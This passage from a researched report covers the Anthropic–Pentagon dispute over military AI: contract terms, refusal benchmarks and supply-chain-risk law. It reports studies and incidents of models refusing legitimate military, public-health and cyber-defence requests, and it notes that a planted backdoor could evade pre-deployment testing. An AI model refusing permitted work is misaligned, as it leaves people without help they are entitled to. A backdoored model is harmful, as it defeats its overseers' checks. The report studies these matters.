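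The Pentagon still only licenses the model, which Stanley described as letting the supplier worry about development. Other suppliers may also keep a closer connection than Anthropic did. OpenAI's agreement to place its engineers with military users would let it see more of how they use its model, though it might not be able to change that use.

### What the developer builds in

Developers have the most control over a model during training, which is also the stage the government can inspect least. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training, and nobody can predict every response by reading them. This is why Michael called Claude a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any similar model, so his concern applies equally to the replacements from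 OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The main protection is testing before deployment. The cloud providers and the Pentagon check the security of each new Claude model. They also give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests. The tests should catch faults that appear in ordinary use. They are less likely to catch faults that appear only in rare conditions, and anyone who planted a backdoor would design it to stay hidden during testing. A backdoor is a real danger in principle, but the government presented no evidence that Anthropic had planted one.

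Built-in refusals also come from training. A model trained to decline a request will still decline it on a classified network, where the developer cannot see or touch the model. A developer can therefore impose a limit through training that it could not enforce through its contract. By contrast, whoever operates the system can usually change or remove filters that run alongside the model. The Pentagon has to find trained refusals by testing, and can then ask the developer for a different version, retrain the model if the licence and its access allow, or buy from someone else.

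### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited Claude's 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the commercial model, as a reason to worry about Anthropic. A public health agency has legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model trained to withhold such information from the public may not recognise those reasons.

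Accounts differ widely on how serious this was. Pirate Wires describes an update that "crippled" the agency's AI systems and raised the administration's fears about who controls the technology. The court found that Anthropic had acted promptly once it learned of the problem, and saw no sign in the record that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with the solution. But the fix took some time, and in the email exchange between Amodei and Michael that began on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's side described the problem as "now almost resolved".

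If Pirate Wires is right that an update caused the trouble, the CDC case shows how a commercial service differs from an installed model. The supplier of a commercial service can change the model or its filters, and customers may find out only when something stops working. On a classified network, the same change would arrive as a new model, which the Pentagon could test and reject if it performed worse than the old one. The case is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic could disrupt Claude Gov during a war. It is better evidence of a more ordinary problem, which is that developers design a commercial model's refusals for the general public.

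### How often models refuse military requests

Researchers have measured refusals in several ways since 2025, and the results range from almost none to almost all, depending on the questions. The highest figures come from *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions that soldiers would realistically ask and that a model might consider unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three of their own on these questions. They first searched each answer for phrases such as "I can't", then used another model to sort the flagged answers into outright refusals, evasions and plain lack of knowledge. They counted blank answers separately.

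| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
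| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. EdgeRunner benefits commercially if general models look unsuitable for soldiers, and it has kept the questions private, although US military staff can ask to audit them. The comparison between models is more informative. Claude, whose maker the government accused of obstructing the military, answered far more of the questions than OpenAI's GPT 5.2.

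The blank answers from Claude 4.5 Sonnet probably came from filters running alongside the model, which a military operator could remove fairly easily. EdgeRunner built its 20B model by further training OpenAI's freely available gpt-oss-20b on military material, but the new model still refused 96.7% of the questions, against 97.0% for the original. Stanley has said that the Pentagon will customise commercial models with its own data. EdgeRunner's result suggests that such training can teach a model about military subjects while barely changing the refusals built in by the original developer.

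Models refuse much less often when researchers give them a whole tactical problem. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries removed, and asked them to recommend a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1% of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3% and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4%. All three refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although those involved similar violence.

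Li and colleagues also scored how often the recommendations respected the laws of war. Claude did best at 92.0%, ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini at 85.0%. The three smallest models hardly ever refused and had by far the worst scores, between 31% and 38.5%, so the data don't support the paper's conclusion that a model's readiness to refuse is unrelated to how lawfully it behaves when it does answer. Refusal rates are still a poor guide to legal judgment, because more capable models probably refuse more and score higher for other reasons. The scores also come from a panel of three models, all of which were among the nine under test.

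*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics rules. The models rarely refused to answer. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%, and the best models got about 95% of the answers right. The researchers had screened the questions for violent content so that keywords would not set off safety filters, which probably kept refusals low. The few refusals tended to be on important subjects, such as when troops may open fire and how they should treat detainees.

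Wording also affects refusals in cyber defence. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer networks. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, although all were legitimate. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Defenders have to use the same terms as attackers, and the models often treated those terms as a sign of bad intent.

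All these studies tested publicly available models, not Claude Gov or the Pentagon's versions of ChatGPT and Grok. They still show why a military buyer would test for refusals, and why one version of OpenAI's contract called for "minimal refusal rates". But the military should want models to refuse some requests. In 2025, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado tested eight models on 322 requests for help in breaking the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of them, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). A supplier that lowers refusals across the board may make models less likely to refuse unlawful requests too. A low overall refusal rate would not reveal this, so the Pentagon would have to test lawful and unlawful requests separately.

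## The dispute over what the military may use a model for

A developer can restrict military use of its model by training it to refuse or by writing a ban into the contract. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over the contract. They exchanged drafts from December 2025 until early March 2026, and according to Amodei, the last obstacle was a phrase about bulk data.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

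Emil Michael became an under secretary in May 2025 and took over the Pentagon's AI work in August. He then began to scrutinise Anthropic's contracts, some of which dated from the Biden administration, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026). In the GenAI.mil talks that autumn, the Pentagon wanted the right for itself, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses", without Anthropic's restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had already been using Claude under Anthropic's preferred limits for two years.

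On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand a rule for every supplier. His AI strategy memorandum (Department of War (2026)) gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", with new ones available to troops within 30 days of public release. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably behave as their makers intend. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute.

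The memorandum left Michael less room to compromise, because an exception for Anthropic would now have contradicted a written order from his superior, and other developers could have asked for the same. The memorandum also made much depend on the word "lawful", since some limits on military AI are policies that the Pentagon writes for itself.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

The emails in the court record begin on 4 December 2025, the date of a negotiating meeting. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Michael asked Amodei about a hypothetical in which Claude could help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged him. Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in the 4 December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call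 them for an exception. Anthropic disputed the Pentagon's version and said that its proposed terms had always allowed missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) describes the two accounts as starkly different, and the emails do not show which is correct.

After weeks of silence, Michael wrote in January that he hoped Anthropic was closer to a "revised POV". Amodei restated his two limits. In an email on 15 January, he said the proposals were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

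Michael replied at some point that the guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He also rejected Amodei's attempt to distinguish defensive from offensive weapons, writing that "there is no distinction in our world". Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings on 15 February, when he wrote that some of Anthropic's intent might have been lost in "the back and forth on legal language" (Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026)).

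The emails stayed polite while the public argument grew harsher. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he repeated the point to the New York Times on 12 February. The press quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The two negotiators complained to each other about the public statements.

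Michael's disclosures show that he also held stock in xAI, one of the companies that stood to replace Anthropic, according to The Next Web, which cites reporting by the Guardian and ProPublica. This is a good reason for caution about his comparisons between suppliers, but it is weaker evidence about his motives in the talks, because he took the position Hegseth had ordered for everybody.

### From the ultimatum to the last draft

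Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. According to Heck, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not suggest that the models were unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

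Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the designation would treat Claude as a danger and the Defense Production Act would treat it as essential. They make more sense as bargaining tactics, because the designation would have made refusal very expensive and the Act might have made it illegal.

The Pentagon sent new contract language the night before Anthropic gave its answer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the wording, "framed as compromise", came with legalese that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei emailed Michael a similar complaint, writing that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

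Amodei (2026) gave Anthropic's public refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He conceded that military decisions belong to the department and that it may choose contractors who share its outlook. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle and said they "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making its models reliable enough for these weapons, he wrote, but the department had not accepted. He said that, as far as the company knew, the two limits had not held back the military's use of Claude.

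President Trump announced the government-wide ban at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired. Even so, Michael kept negotiating. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei what appears to have been a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Amodei described the remaining gap in an internal memo of 27 February that The Information obtained. According to RoboRhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which Amodei found "very suspicious" because the phrase covered exactly the use that worried the company most. Coinlive also places the request at the end of the talks. The account is partisan, since Amodei was writing to his own staff on the day of the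 break and accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying. But it fits with Michael's "very close" remark. If it is accurate, the last disagreement was about surveillance, although Michael has mostly used examples about weapons to defend the Pentagon's position in public.

The two sides did not sign an agreement. By October, Michael was ruling out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

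### The limits Anthropic dropped and the two it kept

The San Francisco court found that Anthropic had agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Neither side has published a full list of the terms Anthropic gave up, but Anthropic's earlier terms were stricter. Its first special terms for governments, announced in June 2024, allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence but kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on malicious cyber operations and on domestic surveillance.

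| Use | Anthropic's government terms, June 2024 | Terms for Pentagon work by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed |
| Offensive cyber operations | Barred | Allowed |
| Weapons development | Barred | Allowed, according to RedState |
| Lethal autonomous warfare | Barred | Barred |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Barred | Barred |

The entry on weapons development comes from RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which describes the ruling. RedState, a conservative outlet, has no obvious reason to make Anthropic look flexible.

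The two remaining limits are narrower than their names suggest. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. Claude could therefore suggest targets in Maven as long as a person decided whether to strike. On surveillance, he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. Anthropic has not said publicly how many Americans an agency would have to watch before it counted as "mass" surveillance.

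Michael described the terms quite differently on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker quotes him summarising Anthropic's position as "You can't use our software for battlefield management applications" and "You can't use it for weapons development." His account has some support, as Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses. Anthropic's policy for ordinary customers still forbids weapons design, so a defence contractor's engineer who used the commercial version to design a missile could be in breach.

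The court record contradicts Michael on the terms that applied to the Pentagon's own work. The San Francisco court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage limits in dispute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the Pentagon, also described Anthropic as having loosened its terms while keeping two prohibitions. The most awkward evidence for Michael is his own memorandum of 2 March. He complained in it that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems", and he called that use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms. His CNBC description would have been fair in 2024. By November 2026, what he said about battlefield management was hard to reconcile with his memorandum, and what he said about weapons development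 was wrong if RedState is right.

### What the rules say about autonomous weapons

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The law of war applies to them as to any weapon, so an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The Pentagon set more specific rules in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and, before the dispute, last revised in January 2023.

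The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each shot, so a commander who studies an area, sets limits of time and place, and launches drones that find their own targets may well meet the requirement.

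Senior officials review most such weapons twice. Before development starts, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the project, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Michael holds the research and engineering post, so he helps decide whether a project may go ahead. Before the weapon reaches troops, a similar group checks that it has passed realistic tests. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent. The reviews are not required for human-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

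On the *All-In* podcast in March, Michael asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones on its own while soldiers sleep on their base. Such a laser would probably qualify for the exemption if an operator supervised it. He also cited Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, which might have 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argued that letting a machine counterattack would carry little risk, because it would happen in space and the target would be a missile.

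Both examples are defensive, and neither involves a machine choosing which people to kill. They are strong arguments against a ban on all autonomy, but much weaker ones against Anthropic's ban, which covered *lethal* autonomous warfare. Amodei had also tried in the emails to separate defensive weapons from offensive ones. Michael's complaint about the wording is fair, though. A missile interceptor does take people out of the loop and automate the attack, so Amodei's public definition seems to include it, whatever exceptions Anthropic was ready to grant. Software engineers working on a missile shield would reasonably want the contract to state clearly whether interceptors are allowed.

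The department can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress. According to RoboRhythms, Amodei's memo noted that the previous administration had set the policy on keeping people in the loop and that Hegseth could change it alone. Hegseth's January strategy already tells officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. A developer that agrees to "any lawful use" also agrees in advance to any later changes to the policy.

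### What the rules say about data on Americans

American surveillance law is strictest when the government intercepts communications or forces a company to hand over records. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a special court to approve most wiretapping of people inside the United States for intelligence purposes. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was ordering phone companies to hand over Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress ended the practice.

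The rules are much looser when an agency buys the data. Phone apps and advertising companies collect people's location and browsing data, which brokers sell to anyone who pays. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's phone location history from the phone company, but the ruling did not deal with purchases. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, told Congress that it bought phone location data that included Americans and did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for this. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require court approval for such purchases, but it did not become law. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, on how much data the Pentagon and other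 agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it (ACLU and CDT 2026).

The Pentagon's manual for intelligence work requires an intelligence office to have an authorised mission and to take extra care with large or sensitive collections. The office may not gather information on Americans solely to monitor free speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. But the manual treats information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it easier to collect.

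A lawful use of a model can still break Anthropic's terms. Suppose a military counterintelligence office suspects that foreign agents are watching a naval base. It buys a year of location records for every phone in the surrounding city, along with browsing histories, from a data broker. It then asks a model to identify each phone's owner, list where they sleep, worship and seek medical care, map whom they meet, and rank all half a million residents by how closely they resemble known spies. The office has an authorised mission, the broker would sell the same data to a retailer, and no phone company was forced to hand anything over. Under the interpretation of the law that the Defense Intelligence Agency gave Congress, the office needs no warrant. Anthropic's terms would forbid the project as mass surveillance of Americans, but would presumably let the same office use Claude to study the movements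 of one suspected agent.

This kind of search was hardly practical before capable models, because the office would have needed thousands of analysts to read the records. That labour cost protected people where the law did not, and AI removes much of it. In his February statement, Amodei argued that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any person's life, "automatically and at massive scale".

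### Testing the Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is about accountability for decisions in war. Officers answer to the secretary, who answers to an elected president, and Congress can question both, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answers to none of them. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that no company would "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions (Fortune (2026)).

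This argument would be very strong if Anthropic had wanted to approve operations one by one, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission. But the San Francisco court found that the claim of an "approval role" rested on Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions to its limits, and Amodei has said the company never objected to a particular operation. The argument is weaker against two fixed bans that the Pentagon knows about before it signs, since it can plan around them or buy from another company. Buying elsewhere was not yet easy in February 2026, when Claude was the only frontier model the military relied on for classified work, so Anthropic's terms had more force than the same terms would have had a year later.

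Michael has also argued that he can't foresee every use and so can't negotiate exceptions one at a time. This argument has some merit, since the models improve faster than the department can write contracts. But Anthropic's 2025 agreement ran for only two years, so the parties would have had to revisit the terms soon anyway.

The claim that existing law is enough is weaker. Buying data on a whole city can be lawful, and the most specific limits on autonomous weapons are the department's own policy. The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to conduct mass surveillance or to remove people from targeting decisions. If so, writing the two bans into the contract should have barely constrained it. Michael's remarks on the podcast suggest why it refused anyway. He wanted a partner who would "work with me on autonomous, because someday it'll be real", and who would not "wig out in the middle".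 He seems to have wanted to keep an option open for the future. A military planner can legitimately want that, but it means that the two sides disagreed about more than principle.

Michael has also objected to the model itself. He told CNBC in March that Claude would "pollute" the supply chain because its makers had built a "different policy preference" into it, and that soldiers could end up with ineffective weapons and body armour. The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports that he was referring to Anthropic's "constitution", the document of values that the company uses in training. By this argument, no contract could have removed the danger, even one without the two limits. That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's efforts, continuing into March, to sign a contract for the model.

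### Testing Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues mainly that Claude isn't good enough for autonomous weapons. In a CBS News interview clip replayed by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that current systems are "nowhere near reliable enough" and have a basic unpredictability that nobody has solved. The WARBENCH tests of nine models give him some support. Only 92% of the best model's recommendations complied with the laws of war, which would be alarming for a weapon that fires without supervision. However, those tests measured advice on tactics, and no published test measures Claude in control of a weapon.

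The Pentagon could reply that it tests whole weapons, while Anthropic knows only the model. Claude might do one small job in a drone, such as interpreting an order, while other software handles the targeting. Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing before anyone uses the complete weapon. An argument based on unreliability also stops applying once the models become reliable. Amodei accepts this in principle in his statement but gives no standard that Claude would have to meet.

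Amodei also said in the CBS interview that an army of drones or robots could operate with no human soldiers to decide whom to shoot. Better engineering would not resolve this objection. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, and a government that wants to turn its army on its own people has to worry that they will. A perfectly obedient drone army would remove that check. Many people will find this the more serious concern, but it is a political judgment rather than a technical one. The Pentagon's point about accountability has weight here, because developers have no special expertise in how to organise an army.

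Anthropic is right about the gap in the law on surveillance. Amodei also made the technical point in his emails that a model could collect more information about Americans than its user intended. This is plausible for a model working as an agent, since it may follow links between people further than its instructions were meant to allow.

Anthropic's contractual remedy is much weaker. Once the model is on a classified network, the company can't see how it is used, and the usual way to fix a gap in surveillance law is for Congress to pass a new law. Anthropic can answer that it was only declining to sell a service, as any company may, and that Congress had looked at the purchase of data and left it alone. The ban would probably have worked mainly through the people using the system. An analyst or a lawyer at a contractor who saw the clause might have objected to a project like the one around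 the naval base, and would have had less to point to without it.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI said its February agreement with the Pentagon kept limits much like Anthropic's. It listed three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores (OpenAI). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* notes that observers suspected the safeguards were weaker, because Hegseth had just refused Anthropic on the same points.

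The contract language OpenAI published gives some grounds for the suspicion. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but not human control over every strike, so the restriction adds little to the directive. The original surveillance clause likewise bound the Pentagon to existing law, including the Fourth Amendment and the 1978 surveillance act, but existing law has the gap for purchased data.

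OpenAI claims one protection against future changes. Its FAQ, quoted in drew337494's *Perfectly Transparent*, says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons policies as they stand today, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, and OpenAI would have to sue its customer to find out.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. It says the Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as drones, and with safety filters that OpenAI runs and updates itself. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines, and its staff also stay involved. It is confident that autonomous weapons and mass surveillance "cannot happen" under the deal (OpenAI). That claim is too strong for weapons, because software in a distant data centre could pick targets and send them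 to drones over a radio link.

These arrangements give OpenAI more control over a working system than Anthropic had. Michael had said he feared a supplier might interfere with a model during a war, yet OpenAI says it continues to run part of the system. The Pentagon accepted this because OpenAI's contract let the government's own rules set the limits on use.

OpenAI then tightened the wording after public criticism. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions that bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data about them. According to The Intercept (2026), he also wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "for example, the NSA", would not use the service. The Intercept found the company's messages that week muddled. Still, the new clause does address the naval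 base case, though an office could argue that it was tracking foreign agents and that the other residents were incidental.

| Developer | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms the Pentagon refused | No lethal autonomous warfare | No mass surveillance | Contract only |
| OpenAI, as amended in March 2026 | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including through purchased personal data | Contract, cloud-only delivery, OpenAI's filters and staff |
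| Google | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| xAI | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Google and xAI most likely accepted the standard clause, though the evidence is indirect. Google's published code stopped restricting weapons development and surveillance in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Tussles with Pentagon as AI Goes to War*. Albergotti reported in February that xAI was already "on board" with the Pentagon's demand. Michael said in March that he wanted to give all the suppliers "the same exact terms" (Fortune, 2026), and the Pentagon has described its later agreements as covering "lawful operational use". It is unknown whether either company also got an addition like OpenAI's.

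If OpenAI's amendment reads as Altman described it, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a restriction on purchased data within days of asking Anthropic to delete one on bulk data. The difference in wording matters legally, because "intentionally" could permit uses that a flat ban on bulk analysis would not. But the two companies' surveillance terms look similar in practice, and the difference seems too small to explain the measures the government took against Anthropic.

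## The legal powers used to cut off a supplier

The government could have stopped using Claude without any special power, by ending its agreement with Anthropic and buying another model. But President Trump and Hegseth also tried to stop other agencies and companies from using it. The powers available to them differ in who makes the decision, what findings are required and which buyers are affected.

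### Ending a contract or debarring a company

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs most federal purchases, a contracting officer can end a contract "for convenience" if they decide that doing so serves the government's interest, even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier gets written notice and is paid for finished work and the reasonable costs of winding down. The decision affects only that contract, and the supplier can challenge it before a board of contract appeals or in the Court of Federal Claims.

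Anthropic's 2025 agreement fell outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), so its own terms governed how the Pentagon could end it. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its appeal brief that the Pentagon had canceled the agreement.

Debarment is the ordinary way to bar a company from new contracts government-wide. An agency official must find a cause, such as fraud or a serious breach of contract. The agency gives the company its reasons and 30 days to respond. Debarment usually lasts no more than three years. Other contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, although the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products. A debarred company can challenge its debarment in a federal trial court. Refusing a new contract term is not one of the usual causes, so the Pentagon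 would have struggled to debar Anthropic on the facts of their dispute.

### Section 3252

Congress created the power that is now Section 3252 in 2010, out of concern that a global technology industry had left military systems open to attack. The U.S. Code section, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, gives the power to the secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. To exclude a supplier, a secretary must consult procurement officials, then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The secretary must also send Congress a summary of the risk assessment and explain which less intrusive measures the secretary considered.

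Until December 2024 the statute also required two senior officials to recommend the exclusion, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress dropped that step, but the Pentagon's own regulations still required it in March 2026. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the assessment instead.

Section 3252 gives a supplier no right to a warning or a chance to reply. The Pentagon tells bidders in a standard provision, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), that it may consider non-public information about them and their suppliers, including intelligence. The secretary can also withhold his reasons, and the law then bars review in a bid protest or in federal court. In Anthropic's case, however, the government filed its whole record on the public docket, and the company could sue in an ordinary trial court.

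The ban covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, and technology that the Pentagon or its contractors buy for use in them. The regulations exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. Section 3252 gives the Pentagon no power over other agencies' purchases, or over contractors whose work is unrelated to these systems.

### Section 4713

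Congress passed Section 4713 in 2018, when it was worried about a Russian cybersecurity company and Chinese telecommunications firms. The head of any executive agency can use it for that agency's purchases. The U.S. Code first requires a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer stating that there is a significant supply chain risk. The agency head must then make the same two findings as under Section 3252, that the action is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available, and specify how many purchases the decision covers.

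On paper, the supplier has much more protection than under Section 3252. It normally receives the unclassified reasons and has 30 days to argue against them before the agency decides. But an agency head who finds that an "urgent national security interest" requires immediate action can exclude the supplier before taking these steps. The agency must then notify the supplier and consider its reply as soon as practicable.

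Hegseth used this exception. According to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June, three months after it took effect, and Anthropic filed a second petition as a precaution. Anthropic disputes that there was an emergency, because the Pentagon had known about the company's limits for more than a year and had just arranged to keep using Claude for up to six months. The Pentagon could answer that a supplier it distrusts is more worrying at the start of a war, and the Iran war began within days of its break with Anthropic.

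Section 4713 also covers far more technology than Section 3252. It applies to nearly all information technology, whether or not the system is related to national security, including cloud services and software that is only a small part of another product. It covers the handling of controlled unclassified information on a contractor's own computers as well. Both sections generally require supply chain risk to be a factor in the purchase or a term of the contract.

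A supplier designated under Section 4713 has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit for review, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). The agency must review each determination every year, and the power expires at the end of 2033. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, the government had never made such a designation before.

### "Sabotage" and "otherwise manipulate"

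Both statutes define a supply chain risk as the risk that someone will interfere with a system, but Congress used different words in each.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise subvert" | "sabotage", "maliciously introduce unwanted function", "extract data" or "otherwise manipulate" |
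| What they might interfere with | A national security system | Nearly any information technology |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" it | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" it |

The Washington case depended on the meaning of "otherwise manipulate". Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. On that approach, manipulation means something hostile, like sabotage, and Anthropic's open refusal of a contract term would not qualify. The government also has an argument, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list and wrote "any person" where Section 3252 has "an adversary".

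According to Anthropic's rehearing petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the D.C. Circuit's majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Under that reading, nearly every software supplier could meet the definition, because every developer arranges how its product works. The real limit on the power would then be the requirement to consider milder measures.

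### Government-wide exclusion orders and the FAR clauses

A Section 4713 designation by the Pentagon does not bind other agencies. A wider ban can come through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that the same 2018 Act set up to manage supply chain risk across the government. The council can recommend exclusion orders, which keep a supplier out of agencies' purchases, and removal orders, which require agencies to take its products out of their systems (U.S. Code). The secretaries of homeland security and defense and the director of national intelligence issue the orders, each for a different part of the government. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to respond, and can seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

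Two standard contract terms pass these orders on to private companies:

- **FAR 52.204-29** applies when a company bids. By submitting an offer, the company confirms that it has made a reasonable inquiry and will not supply or use anything that an order prohibits, or else it discloses the problem.
- **FAR 52.204-30** applies once the company has the contract. The company may not supply or use a prohibited product in performing it. It must check a government website for new orders at least every three months, report any prohibited product it finds within three business days, and put the same term in its subcontracts.

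The government had not issued an exclusion order against Anthropic by April 2026, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's November account of the designation does not mention one. The General Services Administration's October discount on Claude also suggests that no such order was in force. According to Anthropic, the only publicly known use of the 2018 Act before the dispute was against a Swiss company with Russian backing.

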